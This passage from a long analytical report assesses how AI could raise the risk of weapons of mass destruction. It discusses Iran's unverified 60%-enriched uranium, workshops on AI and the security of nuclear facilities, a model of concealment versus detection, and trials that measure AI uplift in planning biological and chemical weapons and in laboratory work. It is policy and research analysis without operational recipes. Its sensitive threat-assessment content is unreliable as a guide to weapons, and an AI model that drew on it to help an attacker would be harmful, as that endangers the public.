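| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |
| Various levels, in other chemical forms | 834.4 kg |

The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is less than a twentieth of the total, but it is a short technical step from weapons grade, about 90%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this does not mean Iran has one.

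Inspections partly resumed after the 2025 attacks. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July, then agreed with the agency in September on how inspectors would return. By November, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November the agency's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the uranium stock, and Iran formally ended the September agreement the same day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran's foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation. The association also thought that the stock of uranium enriched to 60% had likely survived the bombing.

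New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped the inspections again. Since then inspectors have visited only a nuclear power plant, which runs on low-enriched fuel. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could give no information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts". It has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges since February 2021, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran first told it about in June 2025.

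The governments involved disagree about who is to blame. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, with Russia, China and Niger against (Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*). France, Germany, Britain and the United States, which had proposed the resolution, pointed out in a joint statement that the IAEA sees no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors away from the damaged facilities (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

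Iran has responded that it cannot discuss inspections while the US president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, the Associated Press reported in November. It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the IAEA to keep its findings confidential. Iran's complaint is partly reasonable, because a precise account of where the uranium is would also help anyone who wanted to bomb it, though Iran may well find it useful to keep its rivals uncertain.

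Unverified material is not necessarily missing. Grossi said in April 2026 that inspectors had sealed some 440 kg of uranium during their last visit and needed to check that it was still there (UN News, 2026). It may simply be buried under rubble. Inspectors in Iraq eventually accounted for all the reactor fuel that the government had planned to divert, which is an encouraging precedent. But accounting for material gets harder with time. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported that by September 2026 the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's programme for over a year. If someone has moved part of the stock, old seals and records will not show where it went.

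Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium is also over 22 times the total from Stanev and Fetter's 21 seizures of weapons-usable material, which came to less than 20 kg over more than two decades. A theft of 1% of the stock would be comparable to the largest of those seizures, and the outside world might not find out, because the ITDB depends on governments to report their losses.

If Iran's government can still reach its uranium, its main obstacles are the damage to its plants, the remaining technical work and the danger of another attack. Under the product model, having the material makes help with the technical work more valuable. But that value also depends on how much help Iran needs, and it may not need much. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, though Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. Its specialists probably know more than a public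 chatbot would tell them.

A non-state group would still have to steal the uranium or find an official willing to hand it over, and years of war make both more plausible.

### What the 2025 workshops concluded

AI might weaken security at nuclear facilities even if governments stay in control and inspectors do their work. The Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation organised workshops on this risk in 2025, where AI company representatives met international nuclear security experts. Both groups also took part in separate consultations. Case Lackner and Kara describe two online meetings, in July and October, but the Frontier Model Forum says some of the workshops took place in person.

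The participants considered how people might misuse general-purpose AI models, including agents, to steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility. They did not consider weapon design or attacks on AI systems that nuclear facilities use. The organisers left out weapon design because a useful discussion of it would require secret information. Facility security is an earlier obstacle, and AI developers and nuclear experts can discuss it more openly.

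In their background section, Case Lackner and Kara rely on Wier and Bunn when they say that access to material is generally seen as the principal bottleneck. The workshops started from that view and did not test it. Because they excluded weapon design, they could not have shown that design knowledge matters more than people thought. The view may still be right, but the workshops are not independent evidence for it.

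The two reports are better evidence about how specialists think AI might affect security. Participants mainly worried that AI could help an attacker by processing the large amount of public information about nuclear facilities. They expected this to speed up familiar threats more than create new ones. Both reports also stress that facilities have strong physical protection, which an attacker would still have to overcome in person at the most dangerous sites.

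Some of the experts doubted that much of this was new. The Frontier Model Forum adds that other critical infrastructure, such as power grids, faces many of the same risks. Case Lackner and Kara accept that the amount of new help is uncertain, but point out that "frontier AI" means whatever is most advanced at the time. A judgement made in October 2025 is about the systems that existed then, and AI has improved a great deal since.

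Help that only speeds up an existing threat can still matter. Nuclear facilities rely on "defence in depth", several independent layers of security arranged so that no single failure lets an attacker through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a facility has four layers and each stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. One attempt in 10,000 gets past all four. If better-informed attackers reduced each layer's figure to 80%, 16 attempts in 10,000 would succeed, so the overall risk would be 16 times higher even though each layer still looked fairly strong. The workshops produced no estimates of this kind, and nobody has published evidence that AI has weakened any layer.

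### Hiding a programme or finding one

A government that makes its own nuclear material worries more about being caught than about guards. Allison and Herzog examine whether AI will help such a government more than it helps those looking for secret programmes. In their model, introduced earlier, the Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is the ability to conceal a programme minus the ability to detect one. It starts at −30.

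They expect the two abilities to improve in different ways. Companies develop AI for ordinary customers, and a weapons programme can use it without paying for its development. Detection depends more on specialised equipment and slow institutions, and has tended to improve after a crisis. Inspectors gained wider powers, for example, after the world discovered how much Iraq had hidden before 1991. In the model, concealment follows a smooth S-shaped curve,

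P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

where t is the number of years from now and g sets the speed. The number 120 is a ceiling, because even perfect software cannot remove the physical limits on producing material. Detection stays flat except for sudden jumps, of five points in year three and four points in year seven.

The gap then determines the chance that the world will discover a secret programme:

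chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

The 0.1 means that the chance of discovery never falls below 10%, however good concealment becomes. Finally, Allison and Herzog assume a 5% chance each year that some state will start a secret attempt. They get this figure by giving each of about ten technically capable states a 0.5% chance. The 5% is close to the historical rate if one counts the two secret programmes that began after 1991 and were later discovered.

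AI enters the model only through g. In the slowest scenario, the technologies that help concealment double in power every three years at first. In the middle one they double every 25 months, roughly the gap between two generations of OpenAI's models, and in the fastest every seven months. One variation adds a crash programme of investment in detection, with three larger jumps in years one, three and six. In another, more states make an attempt once concealment has a big lead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

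| Speed of AI progress | Ordinary upgrades to detection | Crash programme | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Crash programme, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Fast | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The authors conclude that early investment in detection could contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace, but would achieve much less if it improves very fast. In the fast scenario, concealment overtakes detection within about a year, before most of the detection upgrades arrive.

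### How much the model assumes

The formula for detection works almost like a switch. When concealment is five points behind, the chance of detection is 89%, and when it is five points ahead the chance is only 21%. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from the years in which concealment leads. A shortcut gives almost the same results as the full calculation:

expected undetected attempts ≈ 0.05 × 0.9 × years in which concealment leads.

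In the slow scenario with ordinary upgrades, concealment takes the lead after 6.3 years, leaving 3.7 years. Multiplying 0.05 × 0.9 × 3.7 gives about 0.17, which matches the article's figure. An expected number of 0.17 corresponds to a 16% chance of at least one. The same approximation gives 0.25 for the medium scenario and 0.40 for the fast one; the published figures are 0.26 and 0.40.

The result depends mostly on when the two curves cross, which follows from numbers the authors chose, including the ten-year limit. In the slow scenario, the crash programme seems to remove almost all the risk, but concealment would overtake detection about four months after the ten years end. Over fifteen years with no further upgrades, the chance of an undetected attempt would be roughly 20%. The crash programme delays the risk, and governments would have to keep improving detection to keep it ahead of concealment.

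Two of Allison and Herzog's figures are inconsistent with their detection formula. They chose its steepness to match the IAEA's target of about a 90% chance of detecting a serious diversion, but at the starting gap of −30 it gives almost 100%. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. Under the formula, the chance of escaping detection would fall only from 90% to 85% while concealment is far ahead, which lowers the risk by about 6%. Neither problem changes the direction of the results, but both are good reasons not to quote the percentages as estimates of real risk.

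A more basic question is whether weapons programmes become easier to hide at anything like the rate AI improves. A model that writes software twice as well doesn't make an enrichment plant half as visible. The authors cite the scholar Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to use new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. They reply that commercial AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it well. That is plausible for office work and calculation, but less so for building and running an industrial plant in secret.

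The model also allows detection to improve but never get worse. In Iran, detection got much worse in June 2025 because inspectors had to leave. The loss of access was not caused by advances in AI, and it probably affected what the world knows about Iran's uranium more than any technology Iran could have bought. A more realistic model would include the chance that inspectors lose access to a country and the chance that a government expecting to be bombed will try harder to hide its nuclear activities.

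Allison and Herzog's model still gives strong reason to think that the order of events matters, since a modest improvement in detection before concealment takes the lead can do more good than a large one afterwards. The model cannot show whether AI will help detection or concealment more, because Allison and Herzog assumed how fast each would improve.

### Less material, better protection

Removing material is the most dependable defence because it works however capable AI becomes, but it is limited to what governments will give up. States with nuclear weapons keep most of the material for their arsenals, so what remains needs better protection. In the earlier example, a fifth layer of security that stopped 90% of attempts would cut the number that succeed from 16 in 10,000 to fewer than two. Facilities already use a "graded" approach, giving their most dangerous material the strictest protection.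 Case Lackner and Kara want operators to plan for attackers who have AI and to keep updating their plans, since a fixed checklist would soon be out of date.

They also conclude that the work of reducing the risk will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that it may be better to focus on the security of facilities than on the capabilities of AI models. This conclusion suits the Forum's members, who would otherwise have to do more themselves, but there is also a good independent argument for it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, so a facility that relied on AI companies to refuse dangerous requests would have no protection against people using those models.

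Developers can still make misuse harder. They can use classifiers to flag worrying conversations, and they can remove sensitive information from training data, though the Frontier Model Forum says that researchers do not yet know how well removal works. Developers also have less to filter in nuclear security than in biology. The Forum says it is hard to identify specifically nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself, because so much depends on the security of a particular site. Developers outside government rarely know how a site is secured, and nuclear operators have good reasons not to tell them. Case Lackner and Kara therefore recommend regular, informal meetings in which the two groups can share sensitive information without attribution.

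Governments can also publish less about their facilities, but the civilian nuclear industry has good reasons to publish so much. People who live near a reactor want to know whether it is safe, and independent experts can find mistakes that the operator has missed. Withholding documents also does not remove copies that already exist. Case Lackner and Kara suggest that each state should discuss the right balance between openness and security, and they do not propose a general rule.

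### Using AI to find secret programmes

AI can help the people looking for nuclear programmes as well as those hiding them. Allison and Herzog give several examples. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Intelligence agencies look for suspicious purchases in trade and financial records, and the IAEA is using AI to improve inspections and remote monitoring. These tools and weapons programmes benefit from the same commercial progress. Detection is at a disadvantage largely for institutional reasons, since a promising tool may go unused for years while officials test it and governments argue about sovereignty.

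To shorten that delay, Allison and Herzog propose that governments, international agencies and technology companies jointly offer prizes and grants for new detection tools and deploy the tools quickly. If AI improves very fast, they expect more benefit from controls on AI models and other enabling technologies, and from reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons. Security guarantees can reduce those reasons, because a state that feels safe without a bomb has less need to start a secret programme, even if it could hide one.

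Better analysis also cannot replace inspectors' access to nuclear sites. The IAEA used commercial satellite images to identify damaged buildings in Iran, but it could not say how much enriched uranium the country had. An AI system might find the damage sooner or notice a vehicle that a human analyst had missed, but inspectors would still have to enter the sites and measure the uranium to establish that 440.9 kg of it is still under seal.

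## Biological and chemical weapons: where material is less scarce

Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, seal it and check it later because the amount of uranium doesn't increase on its own. Living organisms multiply, so inspectors can learn little from measuring a biological sample about how much its owner could have a month later. If scarce material limits how much knowledge helps someone build a weapon, AI help is likely to make more difference for biological weapons, because the material is much harder to control.

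### Why skill matters more in biology

Many organisms that cause disease occur in nature, and scientists need to keep samples of them to study and treat the diseases. Universities, hospitals and drug companies use the necessary equipment every day, while only a handful of states have enrichment plants. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that laboratory supplies have become cheaper and more standardised, which makes getting material "less of a bottleneck". Governments restrict the most dangerous organisms and suppliers can check their customers, but these barriers stop fewer people than those around highly enriched uranium.

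Because material for biological and chemical weapons is less scarce, skill is a larger part of the barrier to making them. George Mason University (2024), introducing an interview with the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes acquiring the necessary knowledge as the main obstacle to making a biological weapon.

The earlier formula shows why help from AI matters more when material is less scarce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of getting the material for a biological weapon, a 1% chance of making a working weapon from it and a 50% chance of then using it. The overall chance is 25 in 10,000. If AI makes the middle step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance rises by 10 in 10,000, to 35 in 10,000. In the invented nuclear example, where the chance of getting material was 1 in 1,000, the same help would add only 0.4 in 10,000, or 25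 times less. The middle step could also improve more in the biological example, since a 1% chance could in principle rise a hundredfold and the nuclear example's 20% only fivefold.

The materials for chemical weapons fall between those for nuclear and biological weapons in scarcity. Many have industrial uses, so they are easier to find than weapons-usable uranium, although governments control trade in the ones most closely linked to weapons. But chemicals do not multiply or pass from person to person, so the harm depends on how much an attacker can make and spread. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that attackers would probably have to scale up many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to notice. It therefore gives priority to biological threats that could start a pandemic. To show the possible scale, it cites an estimate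 of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19.

Past attacks give more reason to worry about chemical weapons than biological ones. The database of non-state incidents that Tin and colleagues analysed records 965 deaths from chemical agents, and Aum Shinrikyo used a chemical weapon in Tokyo after failing to get a nuclear one. The case for worrying most about biological weapons depends on an event that no terrorist has caused.

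### Plans on paper

The first controlled studies found little sign that chatbots helped. The best known is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study of models from the summer of 2023. According to Walsh (2024), who reviewed it for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, RAND asked 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack. All the teams had the internet, and some also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Experts judged none of the plans likely to succeed, and found no statistically significant difference between the teams with a chatbot and those without.

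Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Partway through, the RAND researchers added a team with long experience using language models, and it scored almost twice as well as the comparable teams. Walsh concludes that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 with people working alone and reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Critics objected to a statistical correction, without which the result would have been statistically significant. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from the end of 2024, still concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access alone. That conclusion was reasonable given the evidence on 2023 and 2024 models, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

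Anthropic's later trials had clearer results. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Experts from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed checklist. The table shows Anthropic's reported results for two models from 2025.

| Group | Average score | Compared with the internet alone |
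|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.5 times |

Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times the control score, or 70%. That is within Opus 4's margin of error, so the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. Even so, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to defeat the attempt. If a plan that scores 2.5 times as many points still fails, the attacker's chance of success may hardly have changed.

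In an experiment covering all four kinds of weapon, Gupta and colleagues found that an AI model helped least in biology. Their biological trial had 139 participants and their chemical trial had 137. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological plans written with its help, compared with 69% of the chemical ones. They found no material uplift in either field, but they did find that in chemistry the model helped people improve the practical side of existing plans, though it made no clear difference to the science.

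This only appears to contradict the idea that AI should matter most where material is least scarce. That idea is about how much a given amount of help is worth, not how much help a model will give, which could easily be smaller in biology if the work is harder for a beginner to understand. The results may also differ from those of Anthropic's trials because Gupta and colleagues tested another developer's model, gave people hours instead of days, and used a stricter standard for what counted as uplift.

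### What happened in the laboratory

Someone with a good plan still has to carry it out. In 2024 Anthropic gave eight people basic laboratory work, let only some of them use Claude, and saw no sign that it helped. Everyone did surprisingly well. Eight people are too few to settle much, so Anthropic helped pay for a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The assessors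 did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was completing a sequence of three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without AI (6.6%) completed it, so AI made no detectable difference.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because far fewer people finished than the researchers expected. They planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It can rule out a very large effect on beginners, but it could have missed a moderate one.

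Other measures favoured AI slightly. On the task where people did best, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further overall and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or even made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it warrants more caution than the main comparison.

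Small gains on individual tasks may not multiply over a long project. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. In the estimate for the whole sequence, however, AI made success only 1.3 times as likely, with a range of 0.7 to 2.4. One likely reason is that the tasks were not independent, the same problem that complicated Mueller's estimate of nuclear terrorism.

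The researchers supplied the laboratory and its materials, so the trial measured only skill, with acquisition in effect guaranteed. A real attacker would also have to obtain supplies, set up a workplace and avoid attention for months. But real attackers might be more motivated than paid volunteers, and better at using AI. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

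Tests on a computer show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with several AI models did better than novices without them on seven of eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Those with the models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that some people did not know when to trust the models.

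The gap between the two kinds of test matters because developers have relied heavily on computer-based tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025) found that question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the move to the physical world a "significant pinch point". The laboratory trial supports that view, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

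### How Anthropic judges its newer models

There are no published results yet from a laboratory trial of that size on the much more capable models of late 2026. The main public evidence on Anthropic's newest models comes from the company's own assessments, in which it has expressed increasing concern over the year.

In the February report, when its best model was Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had "significant uncertainty" about the risk. It did not know how skilled a real attacker would be, experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, and it could test its models only on safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks. It judged that its models' contribution to the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

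In April, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview that drew on expert testers, automated tests and two uplift trials. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the card, says the model had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, partly because it could save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* later said that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

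By August, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold, according to a news report carried by Webull. This was a precaution, which is weaker than a claim that a beginner could build a weapon with Claude. Anthropic cannot safely show that a beginner could, and the laboratory trial is a good reason to doubt that success on written tests would fully carry over to laboratory work.

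Anthropic says its models have not reached CB-2, the higher threshold for novel weapons, but it changed the wording of that threshold this year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that CB-2 used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The new wording seems more demanding, so a model that would have crossed the old threshold might not cross the new one.

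Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably did not reach CB-2, but they were unhappy with the method. The decision depended mostly on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test gave the model too few resources to show what it could do. Anthropic had let outsiders examine the model for some other risks but had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings.

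The largest recent trials concentrate on people with limited expertise, who may not be the most important users to study. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which researchers had used Claude for advanced biology that could also have helped a weapons programme. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities. The cases show that skilled people ask for this kind of help, though not that anyone was building a weapon. A trial with undergraduates cannot measure how much skilled users gain from that help.

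### Can a chatbot replace practice?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about tacit knowledge, which also divided the specialists on nuclear weapons. Tacit knowledge matters more in biology because someone who overcomes a lack of skill faces fewer other barriers.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is the leading advocate of the view that practice and organisation are the real barrier. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she studied past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and argued that even gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee success. She applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, where she says that written instructions contain only the knowledge their writers could put into words.

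Her best example is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory's staff had samples and extensive instructions, but they could not make the weapon until the designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to local conditions took another three years, and the whole effort took five. This was a state programme with trained staff, plenty of money and no need to hide from the police.

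Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that an AI system can solve the problem by answering questions as they come up, because beginners cannot tell when an answer is wrong and some knowledge belongs to no single person. A team develops shared ways of working that disappear when it breaks up, and good management helps its members learn from one another. Secret programmes tend to hinder this learning because they separate people to avoid detection. They must also make several stages of work fit together, whereas most studies of AI examine only one stage.

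Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that this barrier gives false comfort. They break tacit knowledge into smaller abilities, such as choosing between methods and handling unexpected problems, and argue that a model can give useful advice on most of them. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), summarizing their paper, explains that knowledge stops being tacit once someone can put it into words. Brent and McKelvey point to a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet and carried out a bombing in 2011. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory project and judged the guidance accurate.

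Their argument is a good reason not to treat "tacit knowledge" as a fixed quantity that no machine can supply. But nobody tried to follow the guidance they collected, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that a beginner would succeed. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn a great deal alone, but it is weaker evidence about biological weapons, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes as needing different skills at each of many stages.

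The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at a task that specialists had expected to be hard for anyone who had not learned it in person, which suggests that tacit knowledge is sometimes overrated. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's expectation that beginners will fail at combining stages. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some skills that are hard to describe may be fairly easy to show, so an AI system that could watch someone work and demonstrate a correction might help more than the chatbots of 2025 did.

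The two sides favour different but compatible policies. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to use export controls and inspections to make it harder for programmes to build up expertise, and is wary of regulating new technology based on worst cases. Brent and McKelvey want tests that cover more of what a real project requires, and think broader measures may be needed as well. In their June 2025 draft, they were more pessimistic, warning that it might already be too late for better tests to make much difference. Export controls would be useful whichever side is right about AI.

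### Four kinds of weapon compared

The table below combines these findings with the earlier ones on nuclear and radiological weapons. The entries are rough, and the last column describes both what the evidence suggests and how good it is. Evidence of uplift may be weak because AI gives little help or because nobody has been able to test it properly. For nuclear weapons, the second explanation is at least as likely as the first.

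| Weapon | Scarcity of material | Dependence on skill | Scale of harm | Evidence on AI uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Very high; states control almost all of it | High, though specialists disagree about a crude device | Tens of thousands of deaths or more in a city | Weak: one published experiment, on acquisition and smuggling only, found no material uplift; government tests are secret |
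| Radiological | Much lower; sources are in wide commercial use | Lower than for a nuclear weapon | Probably few deaths from radiation, but possibly billions of dollars in damage | Limited: one planning experiment found material uplift, slightly above its threshold |
| Chemical | Moderate; many ingredients have industrial uses, but governments control some | Considerable, especially for large amounts | Usually local, and dependent on the amount used | Limited: the same experiment found some practical help, below its threshold; Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help |
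| Biological | Lower than for nuclear weapons, and harder to control because organisms multiply | High, and probably the main barrier | From a handful of people to millions if a disease spread widely | Strongest, but mixed: large gains in some planning trials, and small, uncertain ones in a laboratory trial of 2025 models |
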